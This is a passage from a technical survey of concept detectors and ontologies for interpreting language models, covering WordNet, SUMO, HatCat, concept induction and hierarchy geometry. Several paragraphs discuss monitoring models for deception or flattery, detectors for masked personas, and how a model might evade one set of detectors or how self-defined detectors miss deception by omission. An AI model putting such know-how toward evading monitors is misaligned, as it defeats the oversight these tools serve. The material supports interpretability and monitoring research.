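The Library of Congress classes describe what Atlas contains, but they did not influence which concepts entered it, because the concepts were sorted afterwards. Science is the largest class, followed by technology and the social sciences, at 15% each, and medicine, at 8%. Analysis, geometry and algebra alone account for more than 3,700 concepts.

Madsen and colleagues say that this distribution reflects the corpus rather than an editorial choice, but choosing the corpus was itself an editorial choice. Monson and colleagues say they took about a million documents from each major category, so mathematics had roughly as many documents as general web pages. The clustering probably tilted the library further toward technical concepts, because it treated every distinct tag equally, however often the tag appeared, and technical fields have a great many distinct terms.

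*The FineWeb Concept Atlas* (Monson, 2026) describes a second version of Atlas, made by running an improved process on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages selected for their educational value. This version has 16,790 concepts, about half as many as the first. Both the corpus and the method had changed, so it is unclear which caused the drop. The corpus's influence is clear in the names, though, at least 56 of which begin with "Academic", from "Academic achievement" to "Academic writing tasks". The label "matter-of-fact" applies to 83.58% of the chunks, so it does little to distinguish them. The list also has two entries called "Abortion debate", one under political science and the other under philosophy, psychology and religion, so a name alone does not always identify an entry.

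How the builder defines similarity also matters. *From Topic to Transition Structure* (2026) describes a way to group passages from 9,766 Project Gutenberg books by which ones tend to occur near one another, rather than by topic. This method could group two scenes with different subjects because they play similar parts in their stories. Atlas would separate them because it groups tags by meaning.

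Other concepts are missing because nobody asked for them. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) reports that the company's model learned to distinguish British spelling and recognise typing errors without labels for either. Atlas's form for web pages covered topic, purpose and tone, so a tagger filling it in would have had little reason to mention spelling.

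The eight alignment labels are the clearest case of a mismatch between a vocabulary and its use. Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) uses Steerling-8B's concepts to trace and suppress harmful outputs, and acknowledges that the results depend on the quality of the concepts. Content concepts about weapons or self-harm can also help, but those are subjects that a text can be about. A model can flatter or deceive someone while discussing any subject, and a tagger that summarises web pages will rarely write down "flattery". Someone who wants to monitor a model for such behaviour will probably have to write the list of concepts first, as the Toronto group did, and use a mined vocabulary like Atlas for related subjects.

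## What does an ontology add to a list of names?

A builder can use the links in an ontology to test detectors against each other, decide which ones to run and find what is missing. How well this works depends on how strictly the ontology defines those links.

### WordNet, SUMO and description logic

WordNet is a free database of English words organised by meaning. Its basic unit is the synset, and each noun synset links to a broader one. *Linking Lexicons and Ontologies* gives the example of synset 00047131, which contains the nouns "accession" and "addition", the definition "something added to what you have already", and a pointer to the broader synset for acquisition. Niles and Pease used WordNet 1.6 for the paper, which had almost 100,000 synsets, about two-thirds of them nouns.

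The Suggested Upper Merged Ontology (SUMO) defines concepts rather than words. It states their relations as axioms, which are sentences in formal logic that a program can reason from. According to its website, SUMO has about 25,000 terms and 80,000 axioms, including extensions on subjects from hotels to viruses. One entry, AMFMAlarmClock, is a type of AlarmClock that is also a RadioReceiver, so whatever is true of all radio receivers must be true of this clock.

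Description logic is a family of formal languages for combining and comparing classes. The symbol ⊑ means "is a kind of" and ⊓ means "and", so the entry for the clock becomes

AMFMAlarmClock ⊑ AlarmClock ⊓ RadioReceiver

In December 2002, Niles and Pease finished linking every synset in WordNet 1.6 to SUMO. They used three kinds of link:

| WordNet synset | SUMO concept | Link |
|---|---|---|
| plant, flora | Plant | = (same meaning) |
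| Christian Science | ReligiousOrganization | + (SUMO's concept is broader) |
| Underground Railroad | Organization | @ (one particular example) |

Some of these links are loose. SUMO had no concept of space, so Niles and Pease linked the noun "space" to LengthMeasure. WordNet defines Christian Science as a system of religious teachings, but the SUMO concept it is linked to covers organisations. Someone who followed the links to gather training texts for a "religious organisation" detector would get texts about doctrine as well as churches.

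Besides separating the two senses of "bank", an ontology joins words that share a sense. *Manipulating wordnets with wn* (Bond, 2026) includes a diagram in which "taxi" and "cab" lead to the same synset, so a dictionary with one detector per synset has only one for taxis. SUMO also separates concepts with similar names, such as Abort, which means exiting a program without saving, and Aborting, which means ending a pregnancy. Anyone writing training examples can work from the definitions to avoid confusing the two.

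### Checking a child against its parent

Envy is a kind of emotion, so a text that contains envy also contains emotion. A detector for envy (the child concept) should therefore fire only when the detector for emotion (the parent) does. Suppose that both have a cut-off of 0.5 and give these made-up scores:

| Text | Envy | Emotion |
|---|---|---|
| She felt sick whenever she passed her sister's new house. | 0.92 | 0.88 |
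| He wept on the platform until the train had gone. | 0.07 | 0.95 |
| Trains leave every fifteen minutes. | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Her rival's channel has twice as many followers. | 0.81 | 0.22 |

The second text is consistent with the rule, since there are emotions other than envy. The fourth text breaks the rule. It compares two people's success, but nobody in it feels anything, so the envy detector may have learned to respond to comparisons.

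Finding this error doesn't require labeled texts, so the check is practical to run on a very large collection. Suppose the envy detector fires on 50 texts, and the emotion detector fires on 44 of them. The other six break the rule, a violation rate of 12%. If the emotion detector fires on 30% of all texts, an envy detector that fired independently of it would have a violation rate of about 70%, so 12% is fairly good.

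A low violation rate can be misleading, though, because an emotion detector that fired on everything would never produce a violation. A builder therefore also needs to know how often the parent detector gives false alarms. Two detectors can also agree because they share a fault. For example, both might detect only melodrama if their positive examples were melodramatic.

The rule also applies more directly to things than to texts. Every dog is a mammal, but few readers would say that a story about a dog is about mammals. The check is fair only if the "mammal" detector's positive examples include texts about dogs, or at least its negative examples exclude them.

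A violation may come from an error in the ontology itself, rather than from a faulty detector or a model that arranges its concepts differently. The makers of Adimen-SUMO, a version of SUMO in standard first-order logic, used automatic theorem provers to find incorrectly defined axioms, which they then repaired.

### Finding gaps and translating

Linking two vocabularies can reveal what one of them lacks. When Niles and Pease reached WordNet's noun "failing", the closest concept in SUMO was far too broad. They decided that SUMO needed a class for standing in a competition, which would cover passing, failing, winning and losing. Linking to WordNet also led them to add EmotionalState. A builder could link detectors to synsets in the same way and look for branches with few detectors or none. With the Toronto group's four concepts, the builder would find a detector for envy in the emotions branch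 but none for pride or shame.

This method can't find concepts that are missing from the ontology either. Niles and Pease believed their additions let SUMO express anything anyone would want to say in a formal context. It had 1,000 terms at the time, and people have since written extensions with many thousands more.

Links to a shared ontology also help translate between dictionaries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ontology and Information Systems* lists interoperability between software systems among the benefits of an ontology. If one dictionary has an entry called "taxi" and another has one called "cab", a program can match them through their synset. The kind of link determines how exact the match is. Two entries that both have an "=" link to the same SUMO concept should mean the same thing. A "+" link works in only one direction. For example, a text about Christian Science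 is about religion, but most texts about religion are not about Christian Science. Even with an exact match, the two detectors may behave differently, so a careful translator would also compare their scores on the same texts.

### HatCat

HatCat is an open-source project that trains detectors on a hierarchy taken from SUMO and WordNet. Its creator, Possum Hodgkin, has put the code in the public domain and encourages others to train their own detectors. According to HatCat's *Fractal Transparency Web*, a model may learn to evade one set of detectors, but evading many will be harder. This is plausible if the sets are really different, but sets trained on the same ontology with the same method may well miss the same things.

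The hierarchy in the HatCat team's *sumo-wordnet-v4* has 7,269 concepts in five layers. The top layer has five concepts: minds and agents, created things, the physical world, living things, and information. The next four layers have 56, 1,037, 2,069 and 4,102 concepts. The hierarchy has less than a third as many concepts as SUMO has terms (25,000 with all extensions, according to its website), although the team describes it as the complete SUMO ontology.

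The team itself added nine of the concepts for AI safety. One is FalsePersonaState, for personas that mask true beliefs. The name implies that a model has true beliefs behind its persona, but a high score from the detector could not establish that it does.

A hierarchy lets a monitor run fine detectors only when a broad one fires. The monitor starts with the five top detectors, runs the children of those that fire, and continues downwards. In HatCat's hierarchy, a concept in the top layer has about 11 children on average, a concept in the second layer has about 19, and a concept in either of the next two layers has about two. If two detectors fire in the top layer, three in the second, and five in each of the next two, the monitor runs about 5 + 22 + 56 + 10 + 10 = 103 detectors instead of 7,269.

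The drawback of this shortcut is that when a broad detector misses a concept, the detectors below it never run. If each detector catches 95% of true cases and their misses are independent, the monitor will detect a concept in the bottom layer only 77% of the time (0.95⁵), because that concept's detector and its four ancestors must all fire. Lowering the cut-offs for the broad detectors would help, but would also make the monitor run more of the fine ones. The shortcut also makes the parent-and-child check useless, because a child never runs unless its parent fires. To use both the shortcut and the check, a builder has to run every detector on at least a sample of texts.

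HatCat's website advertises monitoring of more than 8,000 concepts with a delay under 25 milliseconds and less than 1 GB of graphics memory, as well as "94% suppression". The website doesn't describe the tests behind these figures or explain what the 94% measures.

HatCat has published part of a test design. Its *lens-gemma-3-4b-first-light-v1* describes 7,947 detectors for Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google. Each detector is a three-layer network trained on 50 positive and 50 negative examples and tested on 20 of each. The description gives no test scores.

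A detector that makes no mistakes on the test's 20 negative examples could still have a false-alarm rate as high as about 14%. With nearly 8,000 detectors, even a 1% rate would produce about 80 false alarms each time they all ran.

The full set of detectors takes up about 5.1 GB, so only about a fifth of them would fit in the advertised 1 GB of memory at once. The 1 GB figure makes sense if the monitor loads detectors as needed, but not if every detector is always running, as the website says. The set's size also implies that each detector has about 320,000 adjustable numbers, which is a lot to fit to 100 examples and makes a detector more likely to learn quirks of those examples. The website also says that the directions used for detection can steer the model, but a three-layer network doesn't have a single direction as a linear probe does.

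A more basic problem is circularity. According to HatCat's website, the project starts from WordNet and SUMO and lets the model "define each concept in its own words". Suppose the model's concept of deception covers only stating falsehoods. If the model supplies the definition and the training examples, the detector will probably miss deception by omission. If it also writes the test examples, the test won't include any omissions, and the detector may still get a perfect score. The Toronto group reduced this risk by having a different model write the examples and comparing its labels with those of human annotators.

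HatCat's use of the model's own words is a reasonable starting point if the aim is to find the model's own concept of "deception". But two models' "deception" detectors may then stand for different concepts, which defeats the purpose of a shared ontology. A small model may also have little information about some of the concepts, such as SUMO's entry for Abinomn, an Indonesian language with about 300 speakers. One remedy would be for the model to write the training examples and for people to write the test examples from the ontology's definitions.

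### Concept induction

HatCat builds a detector for a given name, whereas concept induction searches an ontology for a name that fits something inside a model. In *Toward a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations*, Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2026) used concept induction on a network that sorts photographs into ten kinds of scene, such as kitchens and streets. They tried to name each of the 64 neurons in the network's last hidden layer.

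They began by running 1,370 photographs through the network. For each neuron, the positive examples were photographs that activated it to at least 80% of its highest value, and the negative examples were those that activated it to at most 20% of that value.

The photographs came from a dataset in which people had already tagged the objects. Dalal and colleagues matched the tags to a hierarchy of about 2 million classes derived from Wikipedia. A program called ECII then searched for the class, or combination of classes, that best separated the positive photographs from the negative ones. For neuron 49 it returned footboard ⊓ chain, which applies to photographs that show both. The measure of success was coverage:

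coverage = (positives inside the class + negatives outside it) / all examples

Finally, the researchers searched Google Images for each label and ran the pictures through the network. They counted a label as confirmed if at least 80% of its pictures activated the neuron. They kept some of the pictures for a second test of whether the neuron responded more strongly to them than to pictures for other labels.

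For neuron 1, ECII returned "cross_walk". The neuron responded to 165 of 186 new pictures of pedestrian crossings (89%), compared with 29% of the pictures for other labels. In the second test, it responded to 43 of the remaining 47 pictures of crossings (91%), and again to 29% of the others.

Dalal and colleagues also tried labels from GPT-4, which was given the same object tags, and from CLIP-Dissect, which uses a model of images and text to choose from 20,000 common English words.

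| Source of labels | Neurons with a confirmed label | Passed the second test | Different confirmed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept induction | 20 | 19 | 19 |
| GPT-4 | 27 | 25 | 14 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 8 | 8 | 5 |

GPT-4 named the most neurons, but many of its labels were scenes such as "Bathroom" and "Street Scene", which are close to the network's output categories. Concept induction gave more varied labels, and a person can trace each one through explicit logical steps. But in a separate study, people found GPT-4's concepts easier to understand than ECII's.

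Coverage was a poor guide to which labels would pass. It was above 0.96 for all 50 neurons that ECII labelled, but only 20 of those labels passed. The label for neuron 60, "paper_towels, jar", had a coverage of 0.999, yet none of the new pictures activated the neuron. High coverage is easy to get when negative examples far outnumber positive ones. With 10 positives and 990 negatives, a class that contained none of the photographs would score 0.99.

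The rule for confirming labels is also too lenient, because it ignores how often a neuron responds to pictures for other labels. The rule confirmed neuron 43 as a detector for "central_reservation", the strip between the two sides of a road. The neuron responded to 96% of the pictures for that label, but also to 85% of the pictures for other labels.

Combining neurons worked much better than using one. Neuron 22 responded to 99% of the skyscraper pictures and 55% of the others, while four skyscraper neurons responded together to 81% of the skyscraper pictures and only 13% of the others. This fits the idea that a concept lies along a direction involving many neurons. Linear classifiers using all 64 neurons detected concept induction's labels with 92% average accuracy.

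Dalal and colleagues also calculate error margins for the labels but misinterpret them. Neuron 62, which they associate with buffets, rises above 20% of its highest value for about 12% of pictures without a buffet. They take this to mean that at most about 12% of its detections would be wrong. But if 10 out of 1,000 pictures show a buffet and the neuron detects them all, it will also respond to about 123 of the other 990, so 92% of its detections will be wrong. The same mistake is easy to make with any detector for a rare concept.

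It isn't clear how much the 2 million classes contributed. Most of the confirmed labels are ordinary names for things in a photograph, such as "night_table" and "skyscraper", and hardly any are broader classes such as "furniture". A search through the object tags alone might have found many of the same labels. One could test this by running ECII with and without the hierarchy.

### Concept Layers

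*Concept Layers* (Bidusa and Markovitch, 2025) uses an ontology to choose a small set of concepts instead of naming individual neurons. The paper modifies all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model that turns a sentence into a vector, so that information passes through 100 named concepts before reaching the output.

Bidusa and Markovitch make a vector for each concept by running its name, or a text about it, through the first part of the model and scaling the resulting activation to length 1. A concept's score for a sentence is the dot product of this vector with the sentence's activation. A concept layer replaces the activation's 384 numbers with 100 such scores, then rebuilds an activation from them with a fixed formula and passes it to the later part of the model. This loses some information, so they retrain the later part to imitate the original. The method needs no labelled examples, but it is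 circular in the same way as HatCat's, because only the model determines what each name stands for.

They choose the 100 concepts by searching Wikipedia's graph of categories from the top down. The search favours concepts whose scores vary a lot across a collection of texts, since a concept with the same score everywhere tells the texts apart poorly. A child's variance gain is its variance minus its parent's:

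gain = variance(child) − variance(parent)

Suppose "Entertainment" has a variance of 0.010, and its children "Nightlife", "Comedy" and "Theatre" have variances of 0.019, 0.016 and 0.011. With a threshold of 0.002, "Nightlife" and "Comedy" qualify, since their gains over the parent are 0.009 and 0.006, but "Theatre" does not, since its gain is only 0.001. The average gain of the qualifying children is 0.0075. At each step, the algorithm picks the concept whose qualifying children have the highest average gain and adds those children to the set. If it runs out of candidates before the set reaches 100 concepts, it lowers the threshold.

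Bidusa and Markovitch tested the altered models on news topics (AG News), positive and negative reviews (Yelp) and Wikipedia subjects (DBpedia). They chose one set of concepts using general text and another for each task. These are the accuracies with a single concept layer, after training a new classifier on each model's output:

| Dataset | Original model | General concepts | Task-specific concepts |
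|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 91.63% | 91.78% | 91.86% |
| Yelp | 90.78% | 90.44% | 90.84% |
| DBpedia | 98.25% | 98.39% | 98.32% |

The altered models' answers also matched the original's on 94–99% of texts. When the researchers reused the original model's classifier without retraining it, accuracy on Yelp fell to 87.66% with general concepts and 89.50% with task-specific ones.

So a model can do these tasks almost as well with 100 named scores in the middle. This is weaker evidence for the chosen concepts than it seems, because the tasks are fairly easy and the later part of the model could adapt. A hundred random directions might also have preserved enough information, but Bidusa and Markovitch do not report that comparison.

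They also show that a user can lower a concept's score. Lowering "Economy" changed the verdict on some Yelp reviews from negative to positive, including one that complained about a $7.25 margarita. They give a few examples but don't report how often the change worked or how many other reviews it affected.

The selected concepts vary in relevance. The list for Yelp includes "Nightlife", "Pubs" and "Cuisine", which suit reviews of restaurants and bars, but also "Potato museums", "Germanic religion" and "Antarctica". Bidusa and Markovitch describe this list as having minimal noise, which seems generous, and they did not test whether people found the concepts useful. The search selects for variance rather than relevance, so "Potato museums" could score well because its vector resembles those of texts about food.

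Wikipedia's categories are also organized much more loosely than WordNet or SUMO. Bidusa and Markovitch treat a link between categories as meaning "type of", but the concepts for AG News include "Sports venues" along with "Sports venue architects" and "Disasters in sports venues". An architect is not a type of venue, so it would not be an error for an "architect" detector to fire without the "venue" detector.

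## Do models arrange concepts the way ontologies do?

Linking detectors to an ontology is most useful if the model groups concepts the same way the ontology does. If it doesn't, a detector can do well on its test set and still lead researchers to wrong conclusions about the model. Suppose a researcher fits a "mammal" detector to texts about dogs, horses, dolphins, trout and sparrows, with labels from WordNet. A probe with thousands of weights can probably separate these texts correctly, including the ones about dolphins, but the boundary comes from the labels. If the model's output depends on features that group dolphins with fish, a high "mammal" score for a passage about dolphins will mislead the researcher about how the model will handle it.

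### Early probes for general categories

Jullien, Valentino and Freitas (2022) tested two older families of language models, BERT and RoBERTa, in *Do Transformers Encode a Foundational Ontology?* A foundational ontology contains only the most general categories. The researchers took six categories from an ontology called DOLCE, including biological objects, information objects and cognitive events. For each category they collected 460 examples, each a word in a sentence. "Ventricle", in a sentence about the heart, is a biological object, and "baby" is a "socially constructed person".

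The most accurate probe was right 66% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. A control probe trained on random labels was 27 points less accurate. This difference is called selectivity, and a probe with little of it could have fitted almost any labels. The activations therefore held some information about DOLCE's categories, but the match was loose. The paper also reports accuracies of about 90% after retraining the whole model on the categories. Those results show that BERT can learn DOLCE's categories, but they don't show that it already sorted words that way.

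### Hierarchy as right angles

Probes can show that a model's activations separate two categories, but an ontology also specifies how categories are related. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) makes a precise prediction about how these relations appear in the final layer, whose activation the model uses to predict the next token. The model scores each token in its vocabulary by taking the dot product of the final activation with that token's fixed output vector, then converts the scores to probabilities.

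Park and colleagues treat "animal" as the set of tokens for animals. They require that adding its concept vector to an activation make animal words more likely without changing their probabilities relative to one another. If the vector favoured "dog" over "sparrow", it would partly be a vector for mammals. Every animal token must therefore have the same dot product with the vector, so "cat" is exactly as much an animal as "dog". They expect real models to meet this requirement only approximately.

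The condition also implies that a subcategory's vector is its parent's vector plus a refinement at right angles to it. Here are some made-up vectors with three numbers:

animal = (2, 0, 0)

mammal = (2, 1, 0)

bird = (2, 0, 1)

The refinement for mammals is (2, 1, 0) − (2, 0, 0) = (0, 1, 0). Its dot product with the animal vector is zero, so the two are at right angles. The difference between bird and mammal, (0, −1, 1), is also at right angles to the animal vector, so moving an activation along the animal vector favours neither bird nor mammal. A set of alternatives forms a polytope, a flat-sided shape with one corner for each alternative, so "mammal, bird or fish" forms a triangle.

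This matters for dictionary builders because the vectors for "mammal" and "bird" are similar (their cosine similarity here is 0.8). A detector with the mammal vector as its weights would give the mammal activation (2, 1, 0) a score of 5 and the bird activation (2, 0, 1) a score of 4. With the refinement (0, 1, 0) as weights, the scores would be 1 and 0. Park and colleagues suggest that interpretability methods should look for these refinements.

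They tested the prediction on Gemma 2B and got similar results on Llama-3-8B. From WordNet they took 593 noun synsets and 364 verb synsets that each covered at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary. They rescaled the output vectors to vary equally in every direction, then estimated each synset's vector from 70% of its words and held out the rest. Words in the category should score 1 and other words 0. For the noun synsets, the held-out words averaged close to 1 and random words close to 0. When they shuffled the output vectors among the tokens, the held-out words averaged close to 0. The cosine between a parent's vector and a child's refinement was close to 0, as predicted.

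They also calculated what happens to word probabilities when a contrast between two categories, such as plant and animal, is added to an activation. The figures are average changes in the log of the ratio between two words' probabilities, with standard deviations:

| Contrast added | Effect on that contrast | Effect on a contrast one level down |
|---|---|---|
| Plant → animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | Mammal → reptile: −0.06 ± 1.22 |
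| Fluid → solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | Crystal → food: 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| Scientist → contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | Athlete → player: −0.15 ± 1.14 |

The averages fit the theory well, but the spread is large. A change of 1.22 multiplies the ratio by about 3.4, so making the output more about animals could still favour a particular reptile over a particular mammal by that much. The calculation also uses only the output vectors, so it would give the same result for any text and can't show how the layers below arrange concepts.

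### Would random vectors do the same?

In a space with thousands of dimensions, even two random vectors are nearly at right angles. *Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models*, a critique of the work by Park and colleagues, reports that the polytopes and right angles also appear with random, untrained output vectors. An earlier version, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, found the right angles almost everywhere, including where they should not occur.

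The critics are right about the polytopes. Any three points that aren't on one line form a triangle, so we learn little about how a model represents mammals, birds and fish by finding that they form one.

The right angles are harder to dismiss, because Park and colleagues included controls. In one, they replaced each parent with a randomly chosen concept, and the cosine moved far from 0. This is weak evidence, since unrelated vectors would give the same result. If two vectors have equal length and are at right angles, subtracting the second from the first gives a vector whose cosine with the second is −0.71.

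Shuffling the output vectors is a better control. When the researchers used all of each synset's words, the shuffled vectors also produced right angles, simply because the word lists overlap (every word for a mammal is also on the list for animals). They therefore estimated each synset's vector from a separate random 70% of its words. The real vectors still gave cosines near 0, while the shuffled ones gave about −0.2. The trained vectors therefore have some structure that the shuffled ones lack, although the difference is modest.

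### What word statistics can explain

That structure may come from how often words appear together. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, measured how much more often pairs of words occur near each other than chance would predict. "Tree" occurs near "plant" more often than near "organism", for example. On average, the measure fell exponentially with d, the number of WordNet links between the words:

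co-occurrence ≈ 1.967 × e^(−1.235d)

Each extra link reduces it by about 71%. The early method Word2vec turns words into vectors whose dot products roughly match this measure, so the formula predicts the vectors' geometry.

Take "flower", "tree", "bird" and "fish". "Flower" and "tree" are two links apart, through "plant", while "flower" and "bird" are four links apart, through "plant", "organism" and "animal". The formula gives 1.967 for a word with itself, 0.166 for two links and 0.014 for four. The variation along a direction that separates plants from animals is then

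1.967 + 0.166 − 0.014 − 0.014 = 2.105

and the variation along one that separates flowers from trees is

1.967 − 0.166 = 1.801

The broad division therefore accounts for more of the variation than the narrow one. Nava and Wyart proved that this holds for any regular tree if co-occurrence is positive and falls with distance. The main directions of variation first separate the big branches, then the smaller ones.

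They found this pattern in word2vec vectors and in Gemma 2B's output vectors, across many small trees sampled from WordNet. They also built vectors from the formula alone, without a language model, and these nearly passed Park and colleagues' right-angle test.

Nava and Wyart conclude that the arrangement may be useful to the model but does not arise because it is useful. Their claim about why it arises goes somewhat beyond their evidence. They show that word statistics are enough to produce the geometry, but they don't rule out other contributions to it in Gemma. Their theory doesn't cover how a transformer is trained, and they left out ambiguous words. Still, their result means that right angles alone are not good evidence of a special mechanism for handling hierarchies, because a model could get the arrangement from its training text and make little use of it.

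### Reading a hierarchy and changing it

To find out whether a model uses the arrangement, researchers have to change its activations and see whether the output changes accordingly. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues did this in the middle layers of four Llama and Qwen models, using hierarchies of places, research topics, people, organisations and organisms (*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, 2026).

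For each kind of link, they used a table of weights to approximate how the model gets from a child, such as "Osaka", to its parent, "Japan". They then ran the approximation backwards to get a vector for each parent. For places, they fitted the weights on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on Asia and Africa. A child counted as correctly placed if its activation had a higher dot product with its parent's vector than with any other candidate's.

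For the steering test, they might take the prompt "Paris is part of", subtract the vector for France from the activation for "Paris" and add the one for Germany. This succeeded if the model then gave "Germany" a higher probability than "France". These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Hierarchy | Correctly placed | Steering succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Places | 68% | 67% |
| Research topics | 52% | 35% |
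| People | 89% | 65% |
| Organisations | 93% | 57% |
| Organisms | 72% | 57% |

So the vectors affect the output, at least in this model. Qwen3 14B's results were much less consistent. On a set of examples shared by all four models, its vectors placed 80% of organisms correctly, but steering succeeded for only 12%. Weights fitted to one hierarchy also often placed concepts correctly in another, but steering with them mostly failed. A researcher could therefore find an ontology-like arrangement in activations that have little influence on what the model writes.

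The accuracies don't measure how often models agree with an ontology overall, because Sakata and colleagues kept only the links that a model had identified correctly in multiple-choice questions. This removed many of the cases where the model and the ontology disagreed.

### Specific concepts before general ones

In *Conceptual Hierarchies within LLMs*, Almeida, Zhu and Ning (2026) studied where more general and more specific concepts appear in a model. They used activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of the model into another. In one example, the first text is "A yellow spice from a root is called turmeric" and the second begins "The color of a cherry is". They replaced the activation for "cherry" at one layer with the activation for "turmeric" and measured how much the score for "yellow" rose.

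They repeated this at every layer and took a weighted average of the five layers with the largest effects as the noun's position. A concept's position was the average for its nouns. The dataset had 892 prompts covering 241 concepts. The table gives the percentage of cases in which a concept came at an earlier layer than its direct parent:

| Model | Animals | Food | Trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 62% | 71% | 22% |
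| Mistral-7B | 53% | 67% | 58% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 67% | 73% | 89% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 58% | 78% | 78% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 74% | 76% | 76% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 50% | 63% | 69% |

Almeida and colleagues summarise this as 61–78%, a range that covers 12 of the 18 results. The specific concept tended to come first, and the trend was statistically significant in 14 or 16 of the 18, depending on the test. But the tests treat each pair of concepts as independent. The tree results come from 45 pairs that share only six parents, so one parent with an unusual position could affect many pairs. This may partly explain why the figures for trees range from 22% to 89%.

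The measure is also indirect. Finding the layer at which "turmeric" carries the colour yellow does not show where, or whether, the model represents turmeric as a spice. The researchers also sampled nouns from WordNet but had Grok-3, a language model from xAI, arrange them into hierarchies instead of using WordNet's own links. They preferred Grok-3's link from "food" to "dish" over WordNet's link from "food" to "yolk". The study is therefore some evidence that models handle specific concepts before general ones, but hardly any that they arrange concepts the way WordNet does.

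### Comparing SAE features with ontology classes

An SAE learns its features without labels, so researchers can use them to compare a model with an ontology without first fitting a detector to the ontology's categories. *Disentangling concept semantics via multilingual averaging in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Reilly, Jiménez-Ruiz and Weyde, 2025) used a collection of 16 ontologies about academic conferences, which came with a list of 174 matches between classes, such as "Author" in one ontology and "Author" in another. If the features reflect meaning, matching classes should activate similar features.

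The researchers turned each class into a short text, ran it through Gemma 2 2B, and recorded which features were active. They then did the same with a French or Chinese translation, kept only the features active in both languages, and averaged their values. This was meant to remove features that respond to English wording. Finally, they calculated the correlation between how similar two classes' features were and whether the classes really matched:

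| Text | English only | English and French | English and Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | 0.09 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Longer version | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.35 |

Averaging across languages helped in every case, though barely for the longer texts in French. The best correlation, 0.39, accounts for only about 15% of the variation.

It is also unclear what the remaining features respond to. For one "Author" class, three features remained after the averaging with Chinese. Their automatically written labels mention the token "Sant", numerical outputs and the token "N", none of which relates to authors. The labels may be wrong, or the similarity may come from something other than the meaning of the classes, such as the format of the texts. O'Reilly and colleagues do not report how well simply comparing the classes' names would have worked, although it would have matched the two "Author" classes.

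### When the categories differ

Some of the errors that Sakata and colleagues list for Llama 3.1 8B look like disagreements with human categories. The vectors correctly placed dolphins among the cetaceans (whales and their relatives), but placed cetaceans under fish instead of mammals. This could reflect a coherent alternative that groups animals by where they live. But the vectors also placed Leping, a Chinese city, in both India and Eastern Asia, which contradicts any sensible hierarchy of places. The researchers had already removed links that the model got wrong in multiple-choice questions, so both errors may come from the fitted vectors rather than the model.

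Ontologies can also differ from the categories people normally use. Park and colleagues found WordNet's subcategories of "animal", such as "chordate" and "aquatic vertebrate", too unintuitive for their diagrams, and used lists of words from ChatGPT instead. Most multilingual versions of WordNet also keep the English arrangement of concepts and attach other languages' words to it, as Tufa, Beinborn and Vossen point out in *A WordNet View on Crosslingual Contextualized Language Models*. A model trained on many languages might depart from WordNet because some of those languages divide things up differently.

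The evidence for agreement with ontologies is strongest for broad categories and for the output vectors of single, unambiguous words. It is weaker for the activations that determine what a model writes, which matter more to someone using a detector as a monitor. A builder can test a particular boundary with awkward cases. For "mammal", the builder could fit the detector without texts about dolphins, bats or whales, then check how it scores those texts. The builder could also check whether steering along the detector's direction changes the model's answers about these animals in the same way as its answers about dogs.

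## What can the dictionary be used to ask a model?

The simplest use of a detector is to score one concept in a text, or to track it word by word through a story, as the Toronto group did. With a whole dictionary, researchers can also ask, using a different calculation for each question, which parts of a network respond to a concept, which concepts make up an activation, which would push an output up or down, and which combinations are present at once.

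### Which parts of the network respond to this concept?

Early researchers looked for concepts in single neurons. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) studied networks that recognise photographs. Each unit applies the same small pattern detector at every position in the picture, so it produces a coarse map of where it responded.

To match these maps with concepts, Bau and colleagues assembled Broden, a collection of images with labels for more than a thousand scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. Most of the labels apply to individual pixels. For each unit, the researchers found the cut-off that only 0.5% of its values exceed, enlarged its map to the size of the picture, and marked the region above the cut-off. They then compared the marked region with the labelled one:

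overlap = pixels both marked and labelled / pixels marked or labelled

Both counts cover the whole collection. A unit counted as a detector for its best-matching concept if the overlap was above 0.04. Suppose a unit marks 1,000 pixels, 4,000 pixels have the label "lamp", and 300 are in both groups. The overlap is 300 / 4,700 = 0.064, so the unit counts as a lamp detector even though 70% of the pixels it marks are not lamps. The 0.04 cut-off is low, but other cut-offs ranked the networks in the same order.

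Raters accepted many of the resulting names. AlexNet, an influential early image network, has five layers of these units, called convolutional layers. For the last of the five, raters approved 71% of the method's names and 91% of names written by people. For the first, they approved 37% and 82%, partly because Broden had few words for the simple patterns found there. A unit that responds to something Broden doesn't include gets a low score, however consistently it responds.

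Bau and colleagues also compared single units with random directions. They randomly rotated the space of 256 units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, which replaced each unit with a mixture of all the units. The rotated activations contained the same information, but the number of concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Units in this network therefore matched concepts much better than random directions did, though they may still match worse than directions fitted to the concepts. In the later study by Dalal and colleagues, four skyscraper neurons together were far more selective than one.

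Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff (2020), in *Finding Experts in Transformer Models*, ran a similar search in language models. They used 1,641 concepts based on WordNet senses, each with 100 to 1,000 positive and 100 to 1,000 negative sentences. A unit's score for a sentence was its highest value on any token. They ranked the sentences by this score and calculated the unit's average precision. For each positive sentence, this measure takes the share of sentences up to and including it in the ranking that are positive, then averages these shares. If the only three positives come first, second and fourth, the shares are 1, 1 and 0.75, and the average precision is 0.92.

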